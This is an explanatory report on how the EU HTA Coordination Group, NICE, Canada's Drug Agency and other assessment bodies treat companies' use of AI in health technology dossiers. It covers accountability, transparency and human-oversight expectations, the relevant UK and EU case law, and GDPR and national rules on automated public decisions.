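The Coordination Group adopted its first guidance on AI on 15 July 2026, according to *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026) by Cytel, a consultancy that helps companies prepare for joint assessments. The European Commission lists the guidance under a title that begins *General Principles on the use of Artificial Intelligence* and limits it to preparing the dossier for a joint clinical assessment. The document is a few pages long. McCool's *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use* gives the fullest account and quotes the main passages.

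The General Principles define AI as all machine learning models, including generative ones, whatever their architecture. This covers large language models and the older classifiers that rank abstracts for screening, but not a program that removes duplicate records by fixed rules. Some statistical methods are harder to classify. If examplinib's analysts used machine learning to adjust for differences between the patients in two trials, the definition read literally would include it, though the analysts might consider it ordinary statistics.

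The Group accepts that AI could make the work more efficient but warns that it could also compromise an assessment's completeness and rigour. Its response has three parts, which it calls accountability, transparency and reporting.

**Accountability.** The company remains responsible for the dossier's content, methods and findings. McCool reports that this includes the decision to use AI, its effect on the evidence synthesis and the validity of its output, so a company cannot blame the tool if it submits a wrong survival figure. The company must also make sure that its use of AI complies with the EU AI Act, copyright and data protection law. The Group points out that dossiers are eventually published, which makes copyright and privacy more pressing than for an internal document.

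Under the same heading, companies should maintain human oversight throughout every step that AI assists, and should not fully automate any step unless a person is "ultimately responsible for the quality and accuracy". It should also remain possible to verify that the company followed the Group's existing guidance on methods.

Read alone, the sentence on automation would allow a company to automate all of screening as long as a named person was responsible for the result. The requirement for oversight throughout each step rules this out if that person never looks at what the tool does. But the quoted wording does not specify how much checking is enough. Confirming every exclusion would satisfy it, and checking a sample might, even though sampling is poor at finding rare errors. Cytel is right in principle to call human oversight "non-negotiable", but that description leaves open how much oversight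 is required.

**Transparency.** The company should document where it used AI, for example in searching, screening, data extraction, risk-of-bias assessment, analysis or reporting. It should also identify any output or judgement in the dossier that AI generated or informed. For example, if a reviewer saw an AI tool's suggested risk-of-bias rating for a trial and then made their own judgement, the dossier should still identify the rating as AI-informed.

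A company does not have to disclose AI that it used solely to improve spelling and grammar, such as to correct a misplaced comma. It must disclose using a language model to condense three pages of trial results into one, because the model then determines which results are kept. Rewriting a paragraph for style is a less clear case, but disclosing it would be safer because rewording can change the meaning, for example from "no clear difference" to "similar effects".

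For each AI tool, the dossier must give at least the name, version, date, developer and intended purpose. The makers of examplinib might state which version of a screening tool they used, when they used it, who made it, and that they used it to rank abstracts. If they adapted a commercial tool, documenting the changes is good practice. They should also record their prompts (the written instructions they gave the tool) and provide them if asked during the assessment.

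An assessor can see from the prompts what the company asked the model to do, such as exclude studies published only as conference abstracts. The prompts do not prove that the answer was right, and the same prompt can produce a different answer on another day. For a screening tool, a log of the papers it excluded would often be more useful.

### How binding the General Principles are

The General Principles are guidance. The Regulation allows the Coordination Group to adopt guidance on methods, but not to create new legal duties for companies or to punish them. McCool reports that the General Principles do not change developers' legal obligations. However, some of their content restates duties that already bind companies.

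| Expectation | Binding rule behind it |
|---|---|
| The company answers for the dossier | Yes: Articles 9 and 10 place the duty on the company |
| The evidence is complete and the methods are appropriate | Yes: Article 9 |
| AI use complies with the AI Act, copyright and data protection law | Yes, where those laws apply |
| People oversee every AI-assisted step | None in the HTA Regulation |
| No full automation without a responsible person | None in the HTA Regulation |
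| The dossier discloses where the company used AI | In part: the company must describe its methods |
| The dossier identifies each tool | In part: the template requires details of software used in analysis |
| The company keeps its prompts | No express duty, but assessors can ask for further information |

Oversight is thus the part with the least legislation behind it. The General Principles could, however, gain more force through the binding dossier template for medicines, which requires companies to take account of the Coordination Group's methodological guidance and to describe and justify any deviation from it. If the General Principles count as methodological guidance, companies must justify any departure from them.

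It is uncertain whether the General Principles count as methodological guidance. The Group adopted them, and they concern how companies find, select and analyse evidence, which suggests that they do. However, their title calls them principles, and they refer to the existing methodological guidance as separate and still applicable. They seem slightly more likely to count, because the template covers how a company reached its results, and using AI to select studies is clearly a matter of method. In either case, a company that departs from the General Principles would be wise to explain why, since a paragraph of justification takes little effort.

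Suppose the company that makes examplinib uses a language model to extract survival data from 40 papers, checks none of the data and does not mention the model in the dossier. If the Commission learns of this during its initial check, it could treat the description of methods as incomplete and ask for the missing information. The company could probably fix the problem by honestly describing how it extracted the data. If it refused, the dossier could fail the check and the Group would have to discontinue the assessment. The legal ground would be the incomplete dossier, as nothing in the Regulation allows the Group to stop an assessment merely because nobody supervised a tool.

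If the assessors discover the omission later, they can ask for clarification, the prompts or the extracted data, and the company has between seven and 30 days to reply. The Regulation sets no specific penalty for a poor answer at this stage. But the report must describe how certain the results are, and assessors who cannot verify the survival data have good reason to express doubt. National bodies would then see that doubt when they decide on coverage and price. This prospect is probably a stronger incentive than the threat of discontinuation, especially as the company is not allowed to comment on the results in the draft.

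Publication also adds some pressure, because the Commission publishes the dossier with the final report, apart from confidential information, and academics and competitors can look for invented references or missing studies. The General Principles may have more influence nationally than their status suggests. *Current GenAI Policy in HTA* (2026) found that the German, French and Italian assessment bodies had no dedicated policy on submissions that use generative AI, and deferred to EU-level rules.

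The Commission could make some of these expectations binding without a new statute. Article 9 lets it amend the list of required dossier contents, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. It could use this power to require a statement on AI use. A general duty to supervise AI would be harder to introduce this way, because the power covers the information in a dossier, not the conduct of the people who prepare it. The Commission must review the whole Regulation by 13 January 2028 and can propose changes then.

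### When assessors use AI

McCool notes that the General Principles apply to the companies that prepare dossiers and not to the assessment itself. The title also refers only to the preparation of the dossier. If the assessor used a language model to summarise the examplinib dossier or draft part of the report, the General Principles would not require it to name the tool, keep the prompts or have a person check the output.

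The Regulation's general rules would still apply. The assessor must prepare the draft with the co-assessor's help, the work must be of the highest quality, and the Coordination Group must act transparently. Publishing a report that no one had read would be hard to reconcile with these duties. However, neither these duties nor the rest of the Regulation requires anyone to disclose AI use. The co-assessor, the subgroup and the outside experts might therefore review a draft without knowing that AI had produced part of it, and so without knowing to look for the errors AI tends to make.

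The company can also point out errors in the draft, but only technical or factual ones, and it normally has seven days to do so. If an AI tool had copied a survival figure wrongly, the company that makes examplinib could ask for a correction. But if the tool had led the assessor to judge a sound trial unreliable, the company would probably have no right to object at that stage, because that judgement is part of the results.

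## What do national assessment bodies require of companies that use AI?

The assessment bodies of England (NICE) and Canada expect a company that uses AI to keep a competent person involved and to declare and justify that use. A German institute accepts some machine-learning tools case by case. Two reviews from 2026 found no AI-specific requirements for companies in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Scotland, Ireland or Australia, and neither reported a ban anywhere. The English and Canadian expectations are soft law. NICE's older rules on literature reviews have more force, and they restrict AI though NICE did not write them for that purpose.

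### What NICE expects

The most influential document is NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), a position statement on evidence that companies and external assessment groups produce with AI. It does not cover AI products under assessment. Five of its 16 numbered paragraphs (1, 2, 3, 7 and 8) directly concern oversight.

Paragraph 1 limits AI to uses with "demonstrable value" and lists reduced human oversight among the risks. NICE does not explain how to demonstrate value or whether saving the company time is enough. The makers of examplinib would have a stronger case if they could show that a screening tool had found trials their reviewers missed.

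Under paragraph 2, a company should explain why it chose AI. If a more common and explainable method might be robust, the company should present that method first and use AI as a supplement. Read literally, this would stop a company from relying mainly on AI for screening, because it could always have two people read the abstracts instead. NICE was probably thinking of statistical analysis, since the PALISADE checklist it suggests here concerns machine learning in health economics. But the wording covers every AI method, so a company that relies on a screening tool should address this requirement.

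In paragraph 3, NICE asks companies to discuss their plans with it, early on through its advisory service, NICE Advice, and later with its technical teams. NICE does not require companies to get its approval to use AI.

NICE's central principle, in paragraph 7, is that AI should augment human involvement and not replace it. NICE equates this with having "a capable and informed human in the loop". As an example, it says companies should validate the AI carefully, including externally, and present the results. This is looser than the decision-by-decision checking that "human in the loop" usually implies. Validation measures how well a tool performs overall, which is closer to having a human on the loop. A company that tested its screener on 500 records that two people had already sorted would be following NICE's example, but it is unclear whether someone would also have to confirm each exclusion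 in the real review.

Paragraph 8 lets assessors see the human oversight. The company should declare its use of AI, explain its choice of method and report how it used the AI, including what people contributed. A statement such as "AI assisted with screening" would not be enough, because an assessor could not tell who checked what. The company also remains accountable for everything it submits.

NICE expects more of companies when AI could strongly influence the result. It treats estimating one treatment's effect relative to another's as a higher-risk use. If examplinib's analysts used machine learning to adjust for differences between two trials, they should test how much the result depends on their assumptions and compare it with the results of other methods and existing clinical evidence. Ideally, someone independent would also test the method on simulated data, following a plan fixed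 in advance and without seeing the real outcomes. For any AI method, the company should report the risks it identified and how it addressed them, and provide evidence of its security measures.

### Has NICE revised the statement?

NICE has edited the statement since August 2024 without issuing a new version. The text still carries the version number 1.0 and its original date, but it cites papers from 2025 and recommends ELEVATE-GenAI, a reporting guideline for language models that NICE accessed in October 2025. Another copy on NICE's website, titled *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, does not include ELEVATE-GenAI but has the same wording on oversight, so the edits do not seem to have changed what NICE expects of human reviewers. A company that cites the statement should record which copy it followed and when.

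In its statement of intent on AI, NICE says it will publish best-practice guidance to replace the position statement. The 2026/27 delivery plan commits NICE to a methods framework for AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review by March 2027, which is probably the same project.

### How the statement relates to NICE's procedures

In *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, Sonabend-Friend (2026), an associate director at NICE, describes a position statement as preliminary guidance for methods still in development, whereas NICE's manuals contain its established methods. Under its framework for updating the manuals, NICE can issue a position statement when a topic is important but the evidence is too thin to support a change to a manual. A major change to a manual needs the approval of NICE's board, unless the board delegates the decision.

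NICE's additional resources do not bind committees or companies, according to its manual for technology appraisals (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). The position statement is probably one of these resources. If so, a company could depart from it without breaking NICE's procedures, and a committee could accept evidence that did not follow it.

The manual is harder to depart from, and its rules on literature reviews apply whether or not a company uses AI. More than one reviewer should assess every retrieved record. The company should log ineligible studies with the reasons for excluding them, and report how reviewers resolved disagreements. These rules were meant to guard against human error, but they also matter for AI screening because the passage does not specify whether a "reviewer" has to be a person.

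Suppose the search for examplinib retrieves 6,000 records. If two people screen them all and a tool only changes the reading order, the company satisfies both the manual and the position statement. If one person and a language model each screen all 6,000, a person has still seen every record, but the model has replaced the second reviewer. That is hard to reconcile with the principle of augmenting people, although the company could argue that the remaining reviewer is the human in the loop. If one person reads only the records that the model kept, the company has probably departed from both documents.

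It is also difficult to use AI to record reasons for exclusion in the log. A machine-learning tool that ranks papers may give each one a score, such as 0.03, but a score does not explain why a paper was excluded. A language model can write a reason, such as "wrong patient population", but a plausible reason may still be wrong. In either case, a person may have to read the abstract to produce a log that assessors can use.

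If a submission is incomplete, NICE writes to the company within 21 days of receiving it, and the company has 14 days to reply. NICE will consider terminating the evaluation if, after all reasonable requests, the evidence is still not adequate for the committee to make a decision. A review whose exclusions nobody could explain might lead to termination, but a missing AI declaration seldom would by itself.

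NICE's *Instructions for companies* requires the company's medical director to sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data it holds that are relevant to the evaluation. If an AI tool overlooked one of the company's relevant trials, the signed statement would be wrong. The instructions do not require a similar signature for the use of AI.

### What Canada changed

Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes. Its paragraph on augmenting people repeats NICE's almost word for word, so it is also unclear about how much a person must check. As in England, companies should declare and justify their use of AI. They should also discuss their plans early through the agency's Scientific Advice programme.

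The main changes the Canadian agency lists are a Canadian definition of AI, further points on ethics, and references to Canadian law. The ethical principles include safety, equity and sustainability, but the agency does not specify what a company should submit to show that it has followed them. The statement also makes the use of AI conditional on adequate control of the risks, whereas the equivalent paragraph in NICE's statement makes it conditional on demonstrable value. In practice the difference is small, because the Canadian agency asks for added value elsewhere and NICE also asks companies to address the risks.

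The agency asks companies to follow Canada's voluntary code of conduct on generative AI and, once available, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it expected to become law in 2025. The bill containing that Act lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, so the Act placed no legal duties on companies, although privacy and copyright law still applied.

Canada's Drug Agency went further than NICE's statement in a second document, which the law firm Smart & Biggar dates to July 2026. It covers AI that extracts data for real-world evidence (evidence from routine care rather than trials) from material such as doctors' free-text notes. McCool's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* reports that the agency wants active oversight throughout the work, not "cursory sign off" at the end. Where manual extraction is reliable, it should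 remain the main method.

Suppose the makers of examplinib use a language model to identify from hospital notes the patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. According to McCool, they would have to report the model and its version, settings and prompts. They would also have to describe the expertise of the people who labelled the test records, how those people settled disputed cases, and how well the model performed in different groups of patients. They should also consider how the model's errors could affect the analysis. If it often missed brain metastases, for example, some of the sickest patients would end up in the wrong group, which would distort the survival comparison.

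This guidance does not apply to models that read published papers. But the agency bases it on the same principle, that AI should augment people, so it is a good indication of how the agency would view a reviewer who approved a spreadsheet of AI-extracted results without opening the papers.

### Other countries

*Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) in Health Technology Assessment* (Poimenidou, Nath and colleagues) compared the public guidance of nine assessment bodies. *CURRENT GENAI POLICY IN HTA* covered generative AI in the UK and four EU countries, including Spain, which had no dedicated policy. The table combines the findings of both papers.

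| Country | Body | Position on AI in company submissions |
|---|---|---|
| England | NICE | AI allowed on conditions, in soft law |
| Canada | Canada's Drug Agency | AI allowed on conditions, in soft law |
| Germany | Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) | Validated machine-learning tools allowed case by case |
| Germany | Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) | No AI-specific rule found |
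| France | Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) | Has tested AI, but set no requirements for submissions |
| Italy | Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) | No dedicated policy on generative AI; defers to EU rules |
| Spain | Interministerial Commission on Medicine Prices (CIPM) | No dedicated policy on generative AI; defers to EU rules |
| Sweden | Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) | No AI-specific rule found |
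| Scotland | Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC) | No AI-specific rule found |
| Ireland | National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) | No AI-specific rule found |
| Australia | Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) | No AI-specific rule found |

"No AI-specific rule found" does not show whether the body permits or forbids AI. A company must still meet the body's ordinary standards for searching, selecting and reporting evidence, and an assessor can object to an AI-assisted review that falls short of them. Both reviews are short conference abstracts by consultants, and searches of public documents would miss advice a body gave privately to one company. The Spanish result is also narrow, because the commission sets prices and is not the only public body involved in Spanish assessments.

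Germany needs two rows because the two bodies have different roles. A company submits its national dossier to the G-BA, which normally has IQWiG assess it. The clinical part follows a template, G-BA's *Dossier zur Nutzenbewertung* (2025), which has a methods chapter where a company could describe its use of AI. IQWiG's position comes from its methods paper, currently IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025), of which only the German text is authoritative. The draft in IQWiG's *Allgemeine Methoden* (2022), dated a week after the release of ChatGPT, already listed additions on machine learning. Since the methods paper mainly describes how IQWiG itself works, a company cannot assume that IQWiG will accept the same tool in a dossier.

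The lack of national rules matters less in the EU than elsewhere. Companies preparing a joint clinical assessment have the HTA Coordination Group's General Principles to guide them, and the Swedish and Irish bodies also receive the resulting report. Scotland and Australia are outside that system. Companies could reasonably follow NICE's statement there, but neither country's body has committed to accepting submissions on that basis.

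For literature reviews, the best substitute for national rules may be RAISE, a framework from Cochrane and three other research organisations. Poimenidou and colleagues report that it grades uses of AI on a five-level scale. Using AI to remove duplicate records is acceptable, but fully automating a review or having a language model combine findings across studies is not. RAISE has some indirect weight in England, because NICE tells companies to follow established guidance such as Cochrane's, and Cochrane endorsed RAISE in November 2025.

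This is compatible with NICE's statement, which lists network meta-analysis, a way of comparing several treatments at once, among the possible uses of language models, because NICE describes a model that writes the code for the analysis. A statistician can read that code and run it again, but has no calculation to check if a language model reads 40 papers and only states which drug works best.

### What companies have disclosed so far

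Few published submissions to NICE mention any use of AI. In *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, Yap, Awasthi and colleagues looked for it in cancer submissions published from January 2022 to December 2025. They identified 191 submissions and could obtain the committee papers, which contain the evidence, for 142. A ChatGPT-5 workflow searched these papers for AI-related terms and flagged 49 submissions (35%), but human reviewers confirmed that the company had used AI in only five (3.5%).

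All five companies had used AI in literature reviews. Two described AI or language-processing methods and three named review platforms with AI features, but none gave much detail. An assessor cannot tell from a platform's name whether the company switched on its AI features, or whether those features removed duplicates or decided which trials to exclude. Yap and colleagues found that disclosures often lacked this detail even after NICE published its statement. One other company stated that it had not used AI.

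The external assessment groups called the methods in all five submissions robust and appropriate. This should reassure companies that fear declaring their use of AI will count against them. But it is weak evidence that the AI worked well, because there were only five cases and the assessors had little information about what the AI had done.

The 3.5% figure also measures disclosure rather than use. NICE published its statement almost two-thirds of the way through the study period, so many of the companies had no such guidance to follow. Some may have used AI without mentioning it, which the study could not detect. *CURRENT GENAI POLICY IN HTA* attributes companies' hesitancy and possible non-compliance to the lack of mandatory rules. That is plausible, but its evidence is a review of policy documents, which cannot show how companies behave.

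### Filing one review in three places

Suppose the company that makes examplinib wants to use one AI-assisted literature review for assessments in England and Canada and for an EU joint clinical assessment. An analyst and a language model each screen all 6,000 records, and a second analyst settles their disagreements. The model then extracts results from the 40 included papers, and an analyst checks every number against its source paper. The main things to document are below.

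| Subject | England | Canada | EU joint clinical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | Its value, and why a more explainable method was not enough | The same, and how the company controlled the risks | The purpose of each tool |
| Human role | What people did, and how the company validated the tool | The same | Oversight of every AI-assisted step, and which outputs AI produced or informed |
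| The tool | The method and how the company used it, with the help of reporting checklists | The same | Name, version, date and developer; prompts if assessors ask |
| Risks | Risks found, steps taken and evidence of security | The same | No separate risk report, but the evidence must be complete and verifiable |
| Law | UK law, the government's AI framework and licences | Canadian law, the voluntary code, ethical principles and licences | The EU AI Act, copyright and data protection law |

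The company could meet most of these expectations with one file that satisfies the strictest request in each row. The file should contain the protocol, the tool's details, every prompt, the validation results and a log of each screening decision, with the reason and the name of the person who checked it. The log should also record how often the analysts overruled the model. This number is not requested in any of the three sets of rules, but it would help an assessor judge whether the oversight was real. If the analysts never overruled the model in 6,000 records, either the model was extremely good or they were not checking closely.

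The company should raise the screening method with NICE and Canada's Drug Agency before it starts screening. It would be best to ask NICE whether a language model counts as the second reviewer. If it doesn't, a second analyst can still screen the records. If the company first learned this from a clarification letter, it would have 14 days to do that work.

Both agencies also expect the company to check whether it may put copyrighted papers into the tool, whether it needs a business licence for the tool, and who owns the output. To give the model earlier NICE appraisals, the company needs NICE's approval and a licence, and must pay a fee for international use.

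Validation is harder to plan because, as Poimenidou and colleagues point out, the assessment bodies have not set minimum standards for particular tasks. Suppose the second analyst rechecks a random 500 of the 5,900 records that both the first analyst and the model excluded, and finds no mistakes. Even if 34 of the 5,900 were relevant papers, the sample would miss all of them about one time in 20. The company would have to report the result without knowing whether any of the three bodies would consider it good enough.

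The three filings will probably have different dates, so the company may need to update the search and run the model again. If the supplier has replaced the model by then, the original validation results won't cover the new version. The company would then have to repeat the validation, or keep using the old version if the supplier still offers it.

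## Why must a person answer for an assessment?

An assessment body must be able to explain its recommendation and let those affected challenge the evidence behind it, so someone there has to understand what an AI tool contributed. English case law places these duties on the institution and does not require a person to check every step the tool takes. Germany, France, Italy and the UK have rules on automated public decisions, but only Italy's seem to apply to an ordinary HTA recommendation.

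### The accountability argument

The case for human oversight on grounds of accountability has four steps:

1. An assessment affects patients' access to care and companies' revenue.
2. The people and companies affected may demand reasons and challenge them.
3. Only a person or an institution can give reasons and bear the consequences of a mistake.
4. A person must therefore control what an AI tool contributes.

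An assessment affects access to a drug and revenue from it. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), a Court of Appeal case about an osteoporosis medicine, Lady Justice Smith observed that a drug is likely to have modest sales if NICE does not recommend it as the treatment of choice.

The right to be given reasons comes mainly from public law, which binds the assessment body rather than the company that makes examplinib. But if the company cannot explain how its AI tool chose the studies, the assessment body cannot explain it either.

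A language model can write a plausible reason for excluding a study, but it cannot defend that reason at an appeal, and a court cannot order it to reconsider. An institution can defend its reasons and must obey such an order.

The last step is the weakest, because a person or institution can answer for a result without controlling the tool that helped produce it. Public bodies already answer for results from statistical software that none of their staff could rewrite, and from economic models that universities build. They need enough understanding to explain the result and enough power to change it. The court cases on HTA help show how much understanding and power they need.

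### Eisai v NICE

*Eisai v NICE* is the leading English case on computer models in HTA. Eisai sold a medicine for Alzheimer's disease, and NICE had recommended medicines of that type only for moderately severe disease, which excluded most patients. A university group had built the economic model behind the decision. NICE gave the consultees (the organisations it invites to take part in an appraisal) a read-only copy, so they could see the formulas but could not change an assumption and recalculate the result.

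The High Court found nothing unfair in this, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in May 2008. According to the Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the judges reasoned that the model was central to the appraisal and that Eisai might be able to criticise it, but only with a fully executable version that it could run with its own inputs. NICE objected that releasing this version would take time and money. Lord Justice Richards gave little weight to a possible delay of two to three months, according to extracts from the judgment in *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*. In his view, the refusal put consultees at "a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model".

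Suppose a patient group receives a read-only model for examplinib. The group can see that the model assumes the drug's benefit lasts three years, but not how the estimate of £30,000 per QALY would change if the benefit lasted five. With an executable version, the group can change the duration and see the new estimate.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to hear NICE's appeal. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted it must release executable models to consultees on request.

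The ruling does not entitle consultees to every file an assessor uses. Brasted and Dedman (2009) point out in *A model consultation?* that the judge, Richards, described it as applying well-established principles to a particular context. Richards also said that significant information does not always have to be disclosed, although its degree of significance is a highly material factor.

A later case shows how much context matters. *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010) describes a challenge by Bristol-Myers Squibb after NICE modified the company's model without releasing the new version. The company lost because it had written the original model and could test alternative assumptions in it.

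### What the ruling means for models built with AI

*Eisai* is about whether outsiders can test a model, more than about who or what wrote the code. If a language model writes the code for examplinib's economic model and the finished program runs without the language model, the assessment body can comply by releasing the program and its data. Consultees probably do not need the prompts, because they can change the inputs, read the formulas and look for errors, as they would with a model a person wrote.

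Complying is harder when the AI tool runs inside the economic model. If a machine-learning system predicts each patient's survival every time someone runs the model, consultees cannot test the result unless they can also run that system. Its supplier may want to keep it secret.

In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* (2009), the High Court dealt with a similar problem long before current AI tools. The University of Sheffield had built a model of osteoporosis treatment around equations that predicted fractures. Professor John Kanis owned the equations and had supplied them in confidence. NICE did not release the model, even in read-only form, because readers could have worked out the equations from its results. NICE's own committee members had never seen the model.

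Mr Justice Holman held that NICE must normally disclose the executable model and the data behind it, and should not normally promise confidentiality. If it exceptionally makes such a promise, it must still take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose. He found that NICE had not done enough. Kanis had offered to discuss terms with NICE's chief executive in person, but the chief executive replied with a telephone number and never arranged a meeting. The judge suggested that NICE could have proposed disclosure to named people who signed confidentiality undertakings.

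The same approach could work for a proprietary AI tool. The supplier might let named analysts run the version the assessors used, without handing over the trained model. An assessment body should agree on this with the supplier before it relies on the tool, because the supplier has little reason to cooperate afterwards.

The Bristol-Myers Squibb ruling also has a limit that matters for AI. A company can repeat an external assessment group's changes in its own copy of examplinib's model if the group changes five assumptions and lists them. But if an AI agent makes 40 changes and nobody records them, the company cannot reproduce the result and is in much the same position as Eisai.

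It is less certain whether consultees could demand the records of an AI tool that only selected studies or extracted numbers. Holman's principle covers the data a model depends on, so it probably covers the extracted numbers. A log of excluded papers is less directly connected to the model, but a court might consider it significant if one missing trial could change the recommendation.

Australian law is similar. Syrett describes a case in which Australia's assessment committee rejected Viagra partly because patients had used a rival treatment more than the rival's manufacturer had predicted. The committee had not told Pfizer, Viagra's manufacturer, that it would rely on this information, and the appeal court ruled that it should have. If an AI search found similar information about examplinib, an Australian committee would have to let the drug's manufacturer respond before using the information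 against the drug.

### The duty to give reasons

Servier lost part of its case in the High Court and appealed. Its drug, strontium ranelate, had reduced hip fractures by 36% in a subgroup of 1,876 women at high risk. Servier had chosen the subgroup after the trial began, on the advice of the European medicines regulator, which accepted the result. NICE's committee rejected the subgroup result without giving a reason in its decision, and assumed a reduction of only 15%.

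NICE later explained that analyses of subgroups chosen after the event are inherently weak. The Court of Appeal did not think this was enough. Such analyses can be unreliable, but NICE accepted that some are sound, so it had to explain what was wrong with this one. The committee had also not dealt with Servier's detailed answer to an earlier criticism from the Sheffield group. The court ordered NICE to make a fresh decision. Smith was wary of letting NICE supply new reasons for its original decision, because it might simply justify a flawed one.

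This ruling limits how assessors can use AI to judge evidence. Suppose a tool rates examplinib's main trial as being at high risk of bias because doctors knew which patients were taking the drug. The company has explained that independent radiologists, who did not know, measured the tumours. If the committee adopts the rating without considering that explanation, it repeats NICE's mistake. Asking the tool for a better reason after the company complains would not help, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the original decision. Someone needs to consider the company's explanation and record the reason for the decision when it is made.

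The duty has limits. Servier accepted that NICE need not answer every argument from every participant, and the subgroup analysis was central to its case. The courts therefore have no obvious reason to demand a written human explanation for each of 6,000 screening decisions. They are more likely to ask why the body rejected a trial the company relied on.

Courts are also reluctant to judge the science. Syrett compared six cases from England, Australia and New Zealand. Four challenges succeeded on procedural fairness, while challenges to how the agencies had interpreted the evidence routinely failed. The comparison used the High Court's ruling in *Servier*, but the judges who heard the appeal came closer to judging the evidence, as two of the three discussed which reasons for rejecting the subgroup might be rational.

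In the EU, companies also have a right to reasons under Directive 89/105/EEC, on the pricing and reimbursement of medicines. Article 6 applies to countries that keep a list of the medicines their health system covers. If the authorities refuse to list a medicine, they must give the company reasons based on objective and verifiable criteria and tell it how to challenge the refusal. While the UK was a member state, the High Court held that Article 6 applied to NICE's recommendations, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Bristol Myers Squibb Pharmaceuticals Ltd) v National Institute for Health* (2009). A screening tool's bare score would be a poor reason under this rule, because the company could not verify it.

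### Can an assessment body delegate the decision to software?

A public body must generally exercise its statutory powers itself unless the legislation allows it to delegate them, but it can get help. NICE commissions universities to analyse evidence, and in *Servier* its committee relied on a model it had never seen. Nobody argued that NICE had delegated its decision to the University of Sheffield. Using an AI tool for analysis is similar, provided that the committee remains free to reject the result.

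The position changes if the committee always adopts the tool's recommendation. A body that has discretion must use it, and English courts can overturn a decision if the body merely followed someone else's instructions. The same reasoning should apply to software. A rule that NICE would recommend every drug that an AI model estimates to cost less than £30,000 per QALY would probably be unlawful, even if a committee member signed each recommendation.

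In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a computer-generated letter appeared to reduce a taxpayer's bill. Most of the judges, with one dissenting, held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, a fully automated HTA recommendation in Australia might have no legal effect unless legislation provided for it, which it can do by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

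### Why Article 22 of the GDPR seldom applies

The right in Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Even when an exception applies, the person needs safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data, which an organisation can use in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

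An HTA recommendation on examplinib falls outside Article 22 because it concerns a product and because a committee makes it. A tool that screens papers or builds an economic model therefore does not trigger Article 22, even when it processes patients' records.

Individual funding requests are the exception. If a public insurer uses software to refuse payment for one patient's examplinib without any human involvement, the decision meets all the conditions of Article 22.

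The insurer could try to avoid the rule by having an officer approve each refusal. Laux notes that critics have long worried about such rubber-stamping, and that European data protection authorities require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Court of Justice made the rule even harder to avoid in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders draw strongly on that score to decide whom to accept. By analogy, scoring patients' funding requests with a tool could count as the decision under Article 22, even though an officer signs the letter.

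Patients can also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. If the organisation claims this would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests. This is close to Holman's approach in *Servier*, where confidentiality could limit disclosure but did not automatically prevent it.

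### National rules on automated public decisions

Most national rules leave the same gap as Article 22, because they concern decisions about individuals.

| Country | Main rule | Recommendation on examplinib | One patient's funding request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | An authority may fully automate an administrative act only if legislation allows it and the act involves no discretion or judgement. Social law is looser: automation is allowed unless the case calls for an official. | Outside the rule | Within the social-law version, if a statutory insurer decides |
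| France | An authority must disclose that it used an algorithm in an individual decision and explain it on request. It generally may not fully automate decisions that use health data. | Probably outside | Within the rule |
| Italy | Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. | Apparently within | Within the rule, if a public body decides |
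| UK | People have safeguards against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits on the use of health data. | Outside the rule | Within the rule |

The German rule, in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, does not cover the G-BA's decision on examplinib because that decision is a general rule, not an administrative act in an individual case. Its logic still fits HTA well, because deciding whether a flaw in a trial matters takes judgement. The rule that matters for patients is the looser one in section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, because it governs the statutory health insurers.

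France has an unusual restriction on machine learning. In 2018, its Constitutional Council ruled that authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it worked in their case. No equivalent rule seems to protect a drug company whose product receives a poor assessment, though the company can rely on authorities' ordinary duty to give reasons.

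The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It permits more automated decisions but keeps tight limits on those that use health data, so it changes little for funding requests. It also puts the test of meaningful human involvement, which previously came from guidance, into legislation.

Italy's Law 132/2025 goes furthest. Article 14 covers the measures and procedures of public administrations in general, not only decisions about individuals, so it appears to apply when the Italian Medicines Agency decides whether the health service will pay for examplinib. The agency must be able to trace its use of AI and let those affected know how the system works. It must not let the system replace the person who decides. Article 14 does not apply to the company's own use of AI in its dossier, and it does not specify what the responsible person must check.

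### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI would be the first binding international treaty on the subject, but it is not yet in force. It requires states to adopt measures on oversight and accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and private bodies that act for them, so it could apply to an assessment body and the university group that reviews a dossier for it.

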